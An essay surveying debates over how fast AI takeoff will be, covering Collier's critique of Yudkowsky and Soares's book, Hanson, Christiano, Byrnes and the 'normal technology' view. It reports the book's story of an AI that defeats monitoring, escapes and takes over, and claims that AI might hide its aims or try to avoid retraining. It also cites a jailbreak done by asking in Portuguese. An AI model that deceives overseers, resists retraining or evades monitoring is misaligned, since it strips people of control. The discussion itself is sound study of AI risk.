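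In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Collier argued in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that their case depends on a fast takeoff, which they mention in only two sentences of the introduction. She thought their claim that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence held only if today's systems were too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. Yudkowsky replied to an early version of the review that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff.

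Collier also noticed that the authors had kept their conclusion while their picture of AI changed. They now argue that AI will have alien values because developers grow it through training and cannot design its goals by hand. In 2006 Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion while assuming that programmers would hand-code AI. The two arguments don't contradict each other, since both kinds of AI could be dangerous, but their shared conclusion suggests that the rise of neural networks did little to test it.

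In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, Collier later withdrew the word "foom" as inaccurate but still thought the book needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. In the book's story, a company lets an AI called Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable works out how to escape and take over the world within months. A defender of the book pointed out that its authors describe AI models having similar thoughts about avoiding retraining as early as 2024. Sable succeeds because three technical advances have made it more capable, and the defender thought real models had sometimes combined about as many advances in one generation.

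Collier asked why, in that case, the lessons from earlier models would not help to contain Sable. The defender answered that safeguards have often failed in ways nobody foresaw. For example, companies trained models in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and users got the recipes by asking in Portuguese. Another commenter thought Collier had a point, because Sable develops a new way of thinking overnight that makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring tools. A more gradual story might not include such a step.

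The claim that people get only one shot does not require a jump in ability. Suppose a company releases a slightly better model every three months, and the twentieth is the first that could take over the world. The company would have had nineteen chances to learn from its mistakes, but none with a model that could take over. Gradualists can reply that a method that worked on the nineteenth model will probably work on the twentieth. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI might hide its aims until it could succeed, in which case the nineteenth model's good behaviour would prove little.

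Other critics doubt that there will be a twentieth model in this sense. One critic compared AI to genetically enhanced humans, who might gain wealth and political office over several generations without any single generation seizing power. On this view, control passes gradually to many systems, and people can correct each one.

The book's warning therefore holds even without a sudden takeoff, but the certainty in its title is much harder to defend. Collier said she would have agreed that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic, also did not think smooth progress made AI safe. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he denied believing that things would be fine as long as the trends held, and said he had written about the need to slow an intelligence explosion.

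*IABIED* (2025), a review named after the book's initials, observes that Yudkowsky and Soares used to argue from a fairly sudden foom. They now rely more on the difficulty of succeeding at the first attempt that matters. This changes the main premise of their argument but does not show that either man now expects a gradual takeoff.

### Hanson

Hanson restated his position in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In *AI Risk, Again* (Hanson, 2023), he wrote that the world economy would probably enter a faster mode of growth some time in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. He expected the transition to take about a decade, after which output would double every few months or faster. This forecast was slightly more gradual than his 2008 one, in which the transition would take a few years at most and output would then double every week to month.

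Hanson still thought a foom was possible but very unlikely, because it needed so many things to happen together. One small project would have to find a single extremely powerful innovation and keep it from every rival while the project's power exploded. The project would also have to manage its enormous growth, and its AI would need to be an agent that had its own plans and had passed all the usual tests. He noted that even the three largest innovations in history, which he thought lay behind the human, farming and industrial revolutions, had lifted large parts of the world together. In a podcast that month, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson and Hanania (2023) discussed another reason for doubt, which was that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve slowly.

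Hanson considered chatbots especially unlike the AI that people feared. A few days later he added that a model trained to predict text might match human performance, and might even learn to act, without being able to foom. To foom, he thought, it would have to be very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI, and even then it might fail. METR's 2026 estimate of faster research at Anthropic suggests that models have since moved some way towards this. But Hanson also thought a foom required a company to keep a decisive innovation from its rivals, and none has done so.

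Hanson was less worried than Yudkowsky partly because he compared AI to organisations. Managers already take some benefits for themselves at the expense of owners and customers, and competition keeps this tolerable. Hanson thought people could still grow rich if AI-run businesses took two or four times as much, provided that each business was a small part of the economy. He also thought it was too early to prepare, since nobody in 1500 could have done much to control twentieth-century weapons. Both arguments depend on his forecast of a slow, distributed takeoff. If one project could outgrow the rest of the world, competition would not restrain it, and there would be no time to learn from experience.

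*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* repeats Yudkowsky's old complaint about method, arguing that science progresses by finding mechanisms that explain many observations, so past eras of growth put no firm limit on the next one. Another critic, who hoped to produce the definitive sequel to the 2008 debate, concluded in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that Hanson's position rested on many connected beliefs. That may be why language models changed his position so little, since a surprise about one belief leaves the others intact.

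### Christiano's test and the word "slow"

Christiano kept his definition of a slow takeoff, but he came to think that a fast takeoff by that definition was more likely and that the most abrupt scenarios were less likely. He mainly revised his view of how much the economy will change before AI becomes transformative, and he did not adopt Yudkowsky's view that AI capabilities would jump.

Kokotajlo explained why short timelines make a fast takeoff more likely under Christiano's test. He expects superintelligence within a few years, and once it exists, he expects world output to double within a year. That would leave weaker AI very little time to spread through the economy and double output first.

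Suppose the first one-year doubling happens in 2030, and output grows by 3% in 2026. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to grow by about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. If the one-year doubling came in 2045 instead, weaker AI would have almost two decades to produce a four-year doubling. AI could improve equally smoothly in both cases. If progress is rapid but steady, gradualists could therefore be right about the technology but wrong about the economy.

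A commenter replying to Kokotajlo doubted that a fast takeoff would show up in world output figures, because the measure would be obsolete before anyone had collected the data. If so, the test would miss the fast takeoff it was meant to identify.

Raemon wanted to drop the word "slow" because a smooth takeoff might bring superintelligence sooner. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point with two curves that reach the same level, with the "slow" one higher than the "fast" one at every earlier point. Raemon feared that policymakers new to the subject would hear "slow takeoff" and conclude that they had plenty of time. He would accept "soft" and "hard" as well as "smooth" and "sharp", but thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" had too many syllables for people to keep using.

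One researcher objected that "smooth" also misses the most important thing, how long people have between the first AI that can transform the world and AI that is superhuman in general. A smooth takeoff might leave them a month or ten years. Another participant suggested stating the unit of time, as in "a months-long takeoff". This is probably the clearest proposal, though people would still have to agree on when takeoff starts and ends.

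A third proposal was to measure how quickly AI improves relative to people. If people can learn from AI and use it to understand newer systems, they may keep up with progress that would overwhelm them today. This relative speed is close to what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about in 2008, but none of the new adjectives describes it.

### Byrnes and a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, still expects something close to the old foom. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually discover a much more powerful kind of AI. He guesses this will take 5 to 25 years.

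Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex as a roughly uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and people used it to invent rockets, though it did not evolve for that purpose. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet found. He expects an AI with this core to reach human level after training on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022.

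Byrnes also expects the new AI to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent after at most 30 person-years of research. A team of 15 could do that in two years, and he thinks a single training run might be enough. In Bostrom's terms, the new AI would have very low recalcitrance, so takeoff could be sudden even if nobody put in more effort. Byrnes differs here from Yudkowsky, who emphasised AI's ability to improve itself. Byrnes thinks an AI good enough at research to do this would already have passed the critical stage.

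If he is right, gradual release and tests of language models would give little warning, because developers might not release the new AI before it became superintelligent. Governments also could not control it by monitoring large data centres, since tens of thousands of people or groups could afford to train it.

Christiano's natural reply is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come much earlier. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven when he wrote in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, and argues that a proof can be hard to find without being complicated. His prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, has held up less well, since they already seem to be speeding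 up AI research. They may therefore also help find a better learning algorithm.

Byrnes's best argument challenges gradualists, who say that if more speed or more copies would make AI much stronger, developers will add them early, and something else will limit progress. He answers that they cannot say this about every ingredient. For takeoff to be gradual, something must hold the new AI back for years after it becomes impressive, and he cannot see what it would be.

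A reply to *Foom and Doom 1* suggests that the transition might still be smoother, because developers could get useful hybrids before the new method was powerful alone. They could combine the method with language models, or train a brain-like AI to imitate far more human work than any person could. Byrnes thinks imitation contributes little to brain-like learning. In July 2026 he added that language models have long improved in small steps because they depend on data and computation, and that this pattern would not carry over to brain-like AI.

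Another AI safety researcher gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. They also thought the huge investment in AI was evidence for a slower takeoff, by about two to one. Someone who was 90% sure of a sudden takeoff should then fall only to about 82%. This seems a fair measure of the evidence. Byrnes's theory predicts almost nothing about the growth of language models, so that growth can't confirm it or count much against it.

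### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both sides' picture of takeoff. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products. A better model can appear suddenly, but organisations need years to change how they work. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their factories.

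This fits the record of world output so far, although AI revenue has grown much faster than a slow spread would suggest.

People who see AI as a normal technology assume that fitting it to each new use will take a lot of human work. Many AI researchers reply that other AIs will do this work. Byrnes goes further in his essay, arguing that the work won't be necessary because a sufficiently general AI will learn a job as a new employee does. That would remove much of the delay inside firms, although changing licensing laws and rebuilding factories would still take time.

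A stronger reply is that an intelligence explosion could happen even if few customers adopt AI. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories does not hold back AI companies that use AI to improve AI, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such use has already started. If so, the normal-technology view describes the wider economy better than it describes AI companies.

The need for physical experiments might still slow an AI that had surpassed everyone in the laboratory. Collier made this point about the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which the AI relies on advanced biological manufacturing. The biologists she consulted doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could develop such manufacturing without many rounds of slow, real-world experiments.
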